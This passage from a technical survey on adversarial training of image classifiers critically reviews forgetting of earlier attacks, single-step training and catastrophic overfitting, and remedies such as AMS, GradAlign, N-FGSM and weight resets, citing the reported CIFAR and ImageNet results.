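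The first stage is the exception, with the lowest accuracy in all eight cases and by a wide margin on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This is the best evidence in the table for real forgetting. But a model changes fastest early in training, and more of its correct answers may be ones it barely gets right, so chance could explain part of this gap too.

A second experiment shows much more forgetting. Wang and Ding saved all the attacked images from the last epoch of each stage, including those the model got wrong. They then trained one new model on the saved sets in order, reaching convergence on each before moving to the next and never returning to earlier sets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24% after the model had trained on the last set.

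This shows that a network can forget one set of attacked images while it learns another, but the procedure differs from adversarial training in two ways. The attacks were made against another model's weights and were never adapted to the fresh model. The fresh model also trained to convergence on each set instead of taking one step per attack. In the linear models discussed earlier, that second difference alone determined whether training cycled or settled near the robust solution.

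### Learning from earlier copies of the model

Wang and Ding's remedy is Adaptive Multi-teacher Self-distillation, AMS. It saves a copy of the model every 20 epochs, and the saved copies act as teachers for the rest of training. On each attacked image $x'$, the current model learns the correct label as usual, and an extra term pulls its class probabilities towards those of the teachers:

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(h_{\theta_j}(x') \,\|\, h_\theta(x')\bigr).$$

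Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary adversarial loss, and $h_\theta(x')$ and $h_{\theta_j}(x')$ are the class probabilities from the current model and from teacher $j$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The weight $w_j$ is the probability that teacher $j$ assigns to the correct class, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

If one teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, the first has three quarters of the influence. This weighting is meant to stop bad teachers from passing on their mistakes. But the formula divides by the sum of the weights, so if both teachers give the correct class only 0.05, each has half the influence and their combined influence is as strong as before. Still, removing the weighting lowered a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 51.63% to 50.31%.

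AMS makes the image $x'$ by attacking the current weights, without reusing any old attacks, and then has older copies of the model classify it.

AMS raised the final model's average accuracy on stored attacks from 89.97% to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.62% to 83.73% on TinyImageNet. Wang and Ding take this as evidence that AMS reduces forgetting. But on CIFAR-10 the largest gain was on the newest attacks, from 90.21% to 98.20%, and accuracy on the oldest rose by only about four points. AMS may simply make the model's answers change less between epochs, which would raise accuracy on any set of examples the model had previously answered correctly.

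Their comparison with other continual-learning methods supports this reading. They added each method to standard adversarial training of the same small network on CIFAR-10. The four replay methods could each store 500,000 old examples.

| Added method | How it preserves the past | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.29% | 47.70% |
| ER | Replays old examples | 82.72% | 47.81% |
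| DER | Replays old examples and the model's outputs on them | 82.78% | 48.02% |
| GCR | Replays selected old examples | 82.21% | 47.11% |
| DGC-ER | Replays old examples and corrects the gradient | 82.95% | 48.11% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 83.21% | 49.53% |
| LwF | Matches an earlier copy's outputs | 83.84% | 50.45% |
| AMS | Matches several earlier copies' outputs | 84.45% | 51.63% |

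Replay addresses forgetting most directly, because the model trains on the old attacks again. Yet the replay methods changed robust accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by two to three. EWC and LwF, which limit changes in the weights or outputs without replay, raised robust accuracy by 1.8 and 2.8 points. If forgotten attacks were the main problem, replay should have helped more, so the benefit of AMS probably comes largely from smoothing the model's changes during training.

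Weight averaging also smooths training, and takes much less computation than AMS. On a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES had 53.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, which rose to 53.76% with weight averaging and 54.31% with AMS. On CIFAR-100, AMS led weight averaging by 28.25% to 27.19%. Wang and Ding took the baseline figures from other papers, so differences in training could account for some of the lead. They also don't report TRADES with both methods, which would show whether AMS adds anything once the weights are averaged.

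AMS did improve stronger baselines, raising TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation from 56.17% to 57.36% and a method that trains on a million synthetic images from 63.31% to 63.97%. AMS also doesn't need many teachers. When Wang and Ding saved a copy every 50 epochs instead of every 10, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 51.32% to 51.04%, and training time fell from 23 hours to 13.

### How old a training attack can be

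Old attacks can mislead training because they keep pushing in their original direction after the model has changed. In the two-feature example, with small steps and a new attack before each one, the weight on feature 2 dropped to zero and then stayed within 0.007 of it. If each step instead uses an attack computed one update earlier, the weight overshoots slightly and stays within about 0.01 of zero. With attacks ten updates old, it swings between about −0.03 and 0.07. If the attack never changes, the weight falls to about −0.77, where the model fits the attacked data perfectly and stops learning.

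Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran this last case as a control experiment on real data. The task was to use a person's age, job and similar details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They trained a small undefended network, froze it, and used PGD against it to make ten attacked copies of the training data. They then trained a new network on the original data and the ten copies. For comparison, they trained a third network on attacks against its own current weights.

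The attacks could change only six numerical features, such as age and weekly working hours. The budget is measured in standard deviations of each feature. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, under new attacks against each finished network.

| Test budget | Undefended | Frozen attacks | Current attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.27% | 78.61% | 77.53% |
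| 0.1 | 73.77% | 34.12% | 76.61% |
| 0.2 | 68.58% | 13.17% | 75.55% |
| 0.3 | 62.75% | 4.45% | 74.20% |

Training on frozen attacks was far worse than no defence. At a budget of 0.2, the network trained this way scored 13.17%, whereas random guessing would have scored 50%. On unaltered data, though, it scored slightly better than the other two networks.

A likely reason is that the new network used the frozen perturbations as a clue to the label, just as the retrained model used the extra copy of feature 2 in the two-feature example. Rivas and Frank don't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

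The failure might be milder on images, where a perturbation depends on the individual photograph and is harder to use as a clue. Rivas and Frank used very small models and reported only averages for the frozen attacks, not individual runs. Still, logistic regression showed the same pattern, with 40.38% for frozen attacks and 72.54% for current ones at a budget of 0.2.

### Adding attacks from other models

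Attacks that don't depend on the current weights can still help when they supplement current attacks instead of replacing them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and Papernot, 2017) starts from a weakness in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. The model can lower its training loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by bending its loss surface close to each image so that the gradient no longer points towards a damaging change. This weakens the single-step attack but leaves the model vulnerable to stronger ones.

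Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained this way remained vulnerable to attacks made on undefended models and to a single-step attack that first takes a small random step to leave the distorted region around the image.

Ensemble adversarial training adds perturbations made against other models to the training data. The model can't weaken these perturbations by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify the altered images. On ImageNet, this gave strong robustness to black-box attacks, which are made without access to the model's weights. The most robust model trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences against adversarial attacks.

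Mądry and colleagues compared transferred and direct attacks and showed that robustness to black-box attacks is a weaker property than robustness to PGD against the model itself. The success of ensemble training therefore doesn't show that attacks from other models can replace attacks generated against the current model.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Zheng and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), found that attacks transfer well between versions of the same model from neighbouring epochs. They used this to speed up training by reusing attacks from one epoch in the next.

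Their method, ATTA, keeps the perturbation for each training image and improves it in later epochs. With one attack step per epoch, the update for an image $x$ is roughly

$$\delta_{t} = \Pi\bigl(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta_t, x + \delta_{t-1}, y))\bigr).$$

Here $t$ counts epochs and $\Pi$ keeps the perturbation within the budget. Training computes only one attack step per epoch, but after ten epochs the perturbation has had ten steps, each against slightly different weights.

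ATTA can correct an old perturbation because its last step always uses the current weights, but the correction takes time. With a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget in four epochs if the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign then reverses, the pixel value needs eight more epochs to reach the opposite edge. Carried-over attacks should therefore work well while the model changes slowly and less well when the gradient changes sign often.

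Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA greatly shortens training while matching or improving on the robustness of the methods they tested it against. They also report that accumulated attacks can match or exceed the strength of ordinary attacks made with more steps, which would be hard to explain if attacks became outdated within an epoch.

### Updating the attack and the weights together

Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), reuses the computation inside each weight update. A backward pass can give the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the image. Standard adversarial training uses only one of these gradients from each pass, but free training uses both:

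1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get both gradients.
3. Use the first gradient to update the weights. Use the second to move the perturbation by the full budget in the harmful direction, then clip it back to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had $m$ passes in all.

To keep the total compute the same, training runs for $m$ times fewer epochs. With $m = 8$, for example, 10 epochs take about as much compute as 80 epochs of ordinary training.

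This method's attack is always slightly out of date. In each pass after the first, the weights train on a perturbation computed before their latest update. In the first pass on a new batch, the perturbation comes from different images. This can still work because some perturbations fool a model on many images, which *SORA* (2026) mentions when describing the method.

The table shows how the number of passes per batch affects accuracy on unaltered images and under 20-step PGD:

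| Passes per batch ($m$) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 69.20% | 15.37% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 65.28% | 20.64% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 62.13% | 25.88% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 59.27% | 25.15% |

More passes let the attack adapt further to each batch, and robust accuracy rises until $m = 8$. With ten passes, both clean and robust accuracy are lower than with eight. According to *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020), taking many steps in a row on the same few images can cause another kind of forgetting, in which the model overfits to a batch with too many images of one class. The paper proposes a method that, like ATTA, reuses gradient information between epochs instead of within a batch.

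The best CIFAR-10 result, 46.82%, is about one point above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' model scored under 20-step PGD. An attack that is one weight update old therefore seems enough to match that early baseline, although later versions of standard adversarial training did much better.

"Free" is relative to the compute that ordinary training needs for the same number of passes. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the method still took more than 10 hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 model and two days for ImageNet, while ordinary training took minutes and hours, respectively. Researchers still use the method. *SORA* includes it as a baseline, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it to train the robust models it studies.

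### Training on a sequence of attack types

Forgetting is much easier to see when the type of attack changes as well as the weights. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) consider a company that has deployed a robust model when someone invents a new attack. The company wants to adapt the model quickly without losing robustness to earlier attacks.

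Their main CIFAR-10 experiment introduces four attacks in this order: an $\ell_2$ attack; StAdv, which distorts the image by shifting its pixels; the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255; and Recolor, which changes the colours. The model trains for 100 epochs on the first attack and 10 on each later one. The first rows in the table come from models that train only on the newest attack at each stage. The rows marked "regularised" come from models trained with an added penalty, described below.

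| Latest training attack | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| StAdv | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| Recolor | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |
| $\ell_2$, regularised | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% |
| StAdv, regularised | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% |
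| $\ell_\infty$, regularised | 69.15% | 47.33% | 42.08% | 68.62% |
| Recolor, regularised | 61.58% | 25.77% | 27.43% | 69.26% |

These tests use new attacks against the current model rather than stored images like Wang and Ding's. Without the penalty, training on StAdv cut accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack by 24 points. Training on $\ell_\infty$ then cut accuracy under StAdv by 43 points. Accuracy under StAdv was 3.93% after training on Recolor, barely above the 2.08% measured before the model had trained on StAdv.

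Accuracy under $\ell_2$, however, returned to 70.53% after training on $\ell_\infty$, although the model hadn't trained on $\ell_2$ attacks since the first stage. Both attacks add small changes to pixel values, so resistance to one probably carries over to the other. Forgetting therefore depends on how much the new attack differs from the old one, as well as on how long ago the model trained on the old one. In ordinary adversarial training, consecutive attacks are of the same type and usually similar, which may be why Wang and Ding found so little clear forgetting in their main experiment.

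The penalty, adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation, limits how far an attack can move the scores that the model computes for each class. If $h(x)$ is the list of scores for an image and $C(x)$ contains all the versions of the image that the attack may produce, the penalty for that image is

$$\max_{x' \in C(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2.$$

Dai and colleagues average this quantity over the training images and add the result to the loss, usually with a weight of 0.5. TRADES is similar but measures changes in the output using probabilities instead of scores.

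The reason for the penalty is a bound on the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. If the loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit of change in the scores, then for any one image

$$|\text{loss}_1 - \text{loss}_2| \le M\left(\max_{x' \in C_1(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2 + \max_{x' \in C_2(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2\right).$$

The scores under the two attacks can differ by no more than the sum of their distances from the unaltered image's scores. Dai and colleagues' theorem averages this bound over a sample of images and adds a term for sampling error. The bound doesn't guarantee robustness, because a useless model that gives every image the same scores would also show no difference between attacks. It also depends on the distances for both attacks, while training on only the newest attack directly penalises only one of them.

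With the penalty, the drop in $\ell_2$ accuracy after training on StAdv shrank from 24 points to 8. Part of the benefit came before the sequence began, since the regularised model already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv after training only on $\ell_2$ attacks. But the penalty didn't stop forgetting. Accuracy under StAdv rose to 61.50% when the model trained on that attack, but had fallen to 25.77% by the end of the sequence, well below the initial 48.23%.

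Returning to the earlier attack types works better. One method trains each batch on a single attack chosen from all those known so far, and it chooses attacks that the model handles badly more often. At the end of the sequence, accuracy under StAdv was 44.81% without the penalty and 58.50% with it. The model classified 29.44% of images correctly under all four attacks without the penalty, and 34.92% with it. Like batch mixing in Cai and colleagues' curriculum, this method uses the earlier kinds of attack to make new examples against the current weights instead of storing old ones. That may be why it helped so much more than the replay methods that Wang and Ding tested.

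A different remedy is to give each attack its own part of the model. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) adds small trainable modules to a frozen image model, with a separate router for each attack type to choose among them. Another network picks the router for each image. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, the method had between 60.71% and 64.14% accuracy under each attack, compared with 54.82% to 57.65% for the best competing method. An attacker who knows about the routing could try to send an image to the wrong router, but the reported tests don't include such an attack.

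Training on attacks in sequence isn't necessarily better than training on all of them at once. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues' best sequential method took 27 hours in total and classified 34.92% of images correctly under all four attacks. Training from the start on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.44% but took 61 hours. Choosing one of the four attacks at random for each batch took 13 hours and reached 30.76%. The sequential method had the highest average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.85%, but on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, training on all the attacks from scratch did better. Sequential training is therefore most useful when the later attacks aren't known in advance.

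## Catastrophic overfitting when the training attack stops working

Catastrophic overfitting can erase robustness gained over many epochs in less than one epoch. The weight updates weaken the single-step attack so much that it no longer finds images that fool the model. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure in *Fast is better than free*. Researchers have since proposed more than twenty remedies but still disagree about the cause.

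### How one gradient step can miss

FGSM is a reliable attack only while the loss is nearly linear within the budget. If changing each pixel by $t$ levels in the FGSM direction raises the loss by $t$, then FGSM with a budget of 8 levels uses all 8 and reaches the highest loss the budget allows in that direction.

Training then lowers the loss at $t = 8$. Tramèr and colleagues found that it can do this by bending the loss so that it rises and then falls, for example following $t - t^2/8$, without making the model robust along the whole line. The gradient at the original image is still 1, so FGSM still moves 8 levels, but the loss at $t = 8$ is now no higher than at the original image. The loss is highest at $t = 4$, where it is 2 higher than at the original image. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches this point and stops because the gradient is zero.

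Once the loss has this shape, the FGSM images are as easy to classify as clean ones, and training on them doesn't lower the hump in the loss between the two. This doesn't explain why FGSM training often works well at first and then suddenly fails.

### What the measurements show during a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. It collapsed around epoch 23:

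| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Robustness appeared to double when measured only with the training attack. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong.

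Gradient alignment measures how well the gradient at an image predicts the gradient elsewhere in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\eta}\Bigl[\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change drawn uniformly from within the budget. The value is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are perpendicular. An untrained ResNet-18 has a value of about 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM works early in training.

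A collapsed model can classify attacked images better than clean ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% under FGSM. Nearly all the images that the model classified correctly without the attack were still classified correctly with it, so the perturbation must also have corrected the model's answers on about 11% of the test set. The model has apparently learned to use the perturbation as a clue to the label, like the network that Rivas and Frank trained on frozen attacks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the whole collapse this way, comparing it to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to give a particular answer whenever an input contains a trigger pattern.

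The collapse is much faster than measurements taken once per epoch can show. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall took only 75 batches.

One early sign of the collapse was a drop in the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Images that the model had only narrowly classified correctly tended to fail first. A weak test can miss the collapse completely. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model.

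A collapse can be temporary. In one of Kim and colleagues' runs, robustness to PGD disappeared at epoch 22, returned at about epoch 45 and disappeared again after epoch 72.

### Random starts and smaller steps

Wong, Rice and Kolter found that FGSM could train a robust model if it started from a random point within the budget. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with about 12 minutes of training for each model:

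| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Seven-step PGD, with the same techniques for speeding up training, reached 50.69% in 69 minutes.

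*Fast is better than free* attributes the failures to a lack of variety in the attacks. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8/255, so the model never trains on smaller changes. A random start spreads the attacks through the budget, but a step of 16/255 removes this variety because it moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget from any starting point. PGD also found more of its successful perturbations away from the edge in collapsed models.

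Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and then increasing the change to every pixel to the maximum the budget allows. Training on these images gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD. A model can therefore become robust without training on smaller changes, provided the attack changes each pixel in the right direction.

They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller, and the linear approximation is better over short distances. With a step size of $r\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

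$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}r^3}.$$

With a random start, the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel is about 7.1/255 for a step of 10/255. For a step of 16/255 it is 8/255, the same as for plain FGSM, and training collapses in both of those cases. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% with a random start. Both models used early stopping. Without it, small differences in when they collapsed would dominate the comparison.

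Neither change solves the problem at larger budgets. The random start worked up to 9/255 and gave 0% at 10/255. A shorter step also means that training doesn't cover the outer part of the budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The attack is still FGSM, but the penalty keeps the loss close to linear, so FGSM keeps finding images about as harmful as PGD's. GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. It takes about three times as long as FGSM training because computing the penalty requires the gradient of a gradient. Longer runs still slightly reduced robust test accuracy, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that robust overfitting is a separate problem.

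They also produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't find a comparable filter in deep networks.

### Checking the points in between

Kim and colleagues blamed the fixed length of the attack instead of its direction. Among images that a model classifies correctly both without an attack and after a full FGSM step, they measured *distortion*, the share that the model gets wrong at some shorter step in the same direction. It was zero throughout training with multi-step attacks and rose when FGSM training collapsed. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same pattern in plots of the decision boundary, where a new boundary seemed to form around the attacked images.

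The distortion may start small. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse begins, a few FGSM images already have a lower loss than the original images. In the one-dimensional example, this happens if the loss bends slightly further, to $t - t^2/7$. The work proposes AAER, a penalty on these abnormal examples.

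As a remedy, Kim and colleagues test several evenly spaced points between the original image and the FGSM image. The model trains on the first point it misclassifies, or on the FGSM image if it classifies them all correctly. If it already misclassifies the original image, it trains on that. The attack distribution therefore contains changes of many sizes, and the average size grows as the model becomes more robust.

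This looks like a budget curriculum, so they tested one. They recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as the budget for every image in a new run of FGSM training with a random start. That run still collapsed, so raising the budget gradually was not enough, at least on this schedule. The method seems to have worked because it chose a different size for each image.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives another reason to treat images differently. It trained models on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, and the images with the largest gradients triggered catastrophic overfitting at smaller step sizes than the others.

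After 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues' method with three test points reached 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training took 3.9 hours. GradAlign reached 30.9% in 13.6 hours, and two-step PGD reached 34.8% in 4.5 hours. Adding a second attack step was therefore about as good a use of the extra computation as Kim and colleagues' method. Two-step PGD doesn't always prevent catastrophic overfitting either, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it collapse at larger perturbation budgets.

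### Stronger noise

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, prevented collapse with larger perturbations, which the explanation based on small steps would not predict. Their method, N-FGSM, adds strong random noise to the image, takes an FGSM step from there and doesn't clip the result:

$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\bigr), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}[-k, k]^d.$$

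$d$ is the number of pixel values. The usual settings are $\alpha = \varepsilon$ and $k = 2\varepsilon$, so at a budget of 8/255 a pixel value can change by up to 24/255. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square change is about 12.2/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM.

Larger perturbations alone don't help, since plain FGSM with a longer step still collapsed. With noise of $k = \varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave zero, so a longer step needs more noise. De Jorge and colleagues think that the noise smooths the loss, because their plots of the loss surface resemble those for GradAlign. The noise reduces clean accuracy only slightly, since a random change harms a prediction much less than an adversarial change of the same size.

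Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. Aligning the model's output scores instead of its gradients halved the training time and improved the results. They then found they could also drop the alignment and keep only the noise.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time, but it still needed tuning in difficult cases. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and reduce the step size at the largest budgets on SVHN.

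Results from single runs can also be misleading. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% while FGSM with a random start kept 16.49%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen FGSM with a random start collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM survived.

### Weight drift

To look for the cause in the weights, Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and their moving average every 100 batches. The average used $\beta = 0.9995$, so it covered roughly the last 2,000 updates. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

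Over the 100 batches that contained the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% under the same attack. To measure this, Pan had to recompute the batch normalisation statistics for the averaged weights, which otherwise performed no better than chance.

The averaged weights can still collapse later. Pan checked 11 CIFAR-10 runs from an existing benchmark in which the current weights had collapsed. In four of them, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights, and in the other seven they had not collapsed by the end of training. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs where Pan could measure the delay, 1 to 29 epochs after the current weights.

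Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ to the current weights $\theta$,

$$\theta(\lambda) = \bar\theta + \lambda(\theta - \bar\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and computed new training attacks at each point. For the pairs saved after the collapse, the model lost 69% to 77% of its PGD accuracy along the line, with the sharpest fall starting at a $\lambda$ of 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level the whole way and was no lower at the collapsed end.

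Pan concludes from this that the training loss doesn't push the weights toward the collapse or away from it. On this account, gradient noise moves the weights in a direction that hardly affects the loss, and averaging cancels much of that movement. In the earlier explanations, by contrast, bending the loss surface reduces the training loss.

One problem with Pan's conclusion is that the training settings use label smoothing of 0.4, which stops the loss from getting close to zero. If that share of each label is spread evenly over the ten classes, perfect predictions have a loss of 1.44 and a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change could then be between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two values, which isn't negligible.

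The other problem is that Pan attributes a later failure with plain FGSM, which the interpolation experiment also used, to a persistent bias in its drift. If the weights drift steadily in one direction, something is causing it, and the training loss is an obvious candidate. The interpolation experiment still shows that no high barrier in the training loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones.

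### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their average when robustness starts to fall. Later attacks then run against weights for which a single step still finds harmful images. It works like this:

1. Train with a single-step attack and two penalties that keep the model's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.
2. After each epoch, measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.
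3. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, reset the weights to their average.
4. Leave at least three epochs between resets, and stop after five.

The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In healthy runs, held-out accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first abnormal epoch of a collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. In one run, resetting at a threshold of 8 points gave 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, after the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting the same run at epoch 18, without any measurement, gave 49.99%, so the recovery comes from the reset and not from Pan's detection method.

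Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs ended at about 7.5% and the other two at about 50.7%. With resets available, all four ended between 50.19% and 50.61%. Resets can explain at most one of the two recoveries, because only one of the runs that had collapsed triggered any. That run reset three times according to Pan's text and four times according to the table.

The rule would also have missed that run's original collapse, because held-out accuracy stayed at about 59% while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%. Pan acknowledges that the method can't detect this kind of failure, and that adding measurements to the code can change which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

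The reset also works only if the average it returns to is robust. With plain FGSM, the reset gave only 38.34%, about what plain FGSM achieves without the reset if one keeps its best weights. A continuous pull towards the average failed in one of five runs, and a stronger pull ruined training.

### The remedies under one protocol

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan created with Xin Yao, compares more than twenty fast methods using the same networks, data and training schedule. The next table shows the benchmark's results beside Pan's. All figures are accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after 100 epochs of training, using the weights that did best on held-out images. Plain FGSM scores above zero because the weights were chosen this way.

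| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Kim and colleagues | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-AAER | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
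| Pan, with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

N-AAER is a version of the penalty on abnormal examples. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations made earlier in training. LIET, which Pan and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to remove the label information that collapsed models seem to use as a clue. The table doesn't include *SORA*, a 2026 method that uses second-order information about the loss to make its attacks.

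Several averages come from runs that varied widely. The standard deviation is 5.3 points for the random start on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 points for N-AAER on Tiny ImageNet, where it exceeds the mean.

The methods ran for the same number of epochs, but their training times differed. Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest of the faster methods and about two for PGD. It gains about half a point on each dataset over those faster methods but takes 30% to 50% longer. The results don't show how the faster methods would perform with the extra time.

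Pan's lead on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet comes from the two penalties, because the final runs on those datasets never triggered a reset. Pan tuned the penalties' strengths for each dataset. On CIFAR-100, an earlier setting averaged 26.10%, below LIET, and the strength that worked best on CIFAR-10 gave 11.20%.

Single-step training may also look better at 8/255 than at a larger perturbation budget. De Jorge and colleagues found that ten-step PGD's advantage over N-FGSM grew with the budget, even where N-FGSM didn't collapse.

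## Robust overfitting and attack distributions that become harder to learn

Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting, and it happens even when the training attack keeps working. The model continues to improve on attacked training images but eventually gets worse on attacked test images.

### The fall after the learning-rate drop

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described the effect in a network trained and tested with PGD at 8/255. They lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on attacked test images briefly fell to 43.2%. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the error on attacked training images was close to zero.

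Ordinary training rarely causes overfitting like this. A network that fits the unaltered CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly still misclassifies only about 4% of the unaltered test images.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which keeps the model from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* that the conventional alternatives Rice's team tried, such as data augmentation and explicit regularisation, did no better.

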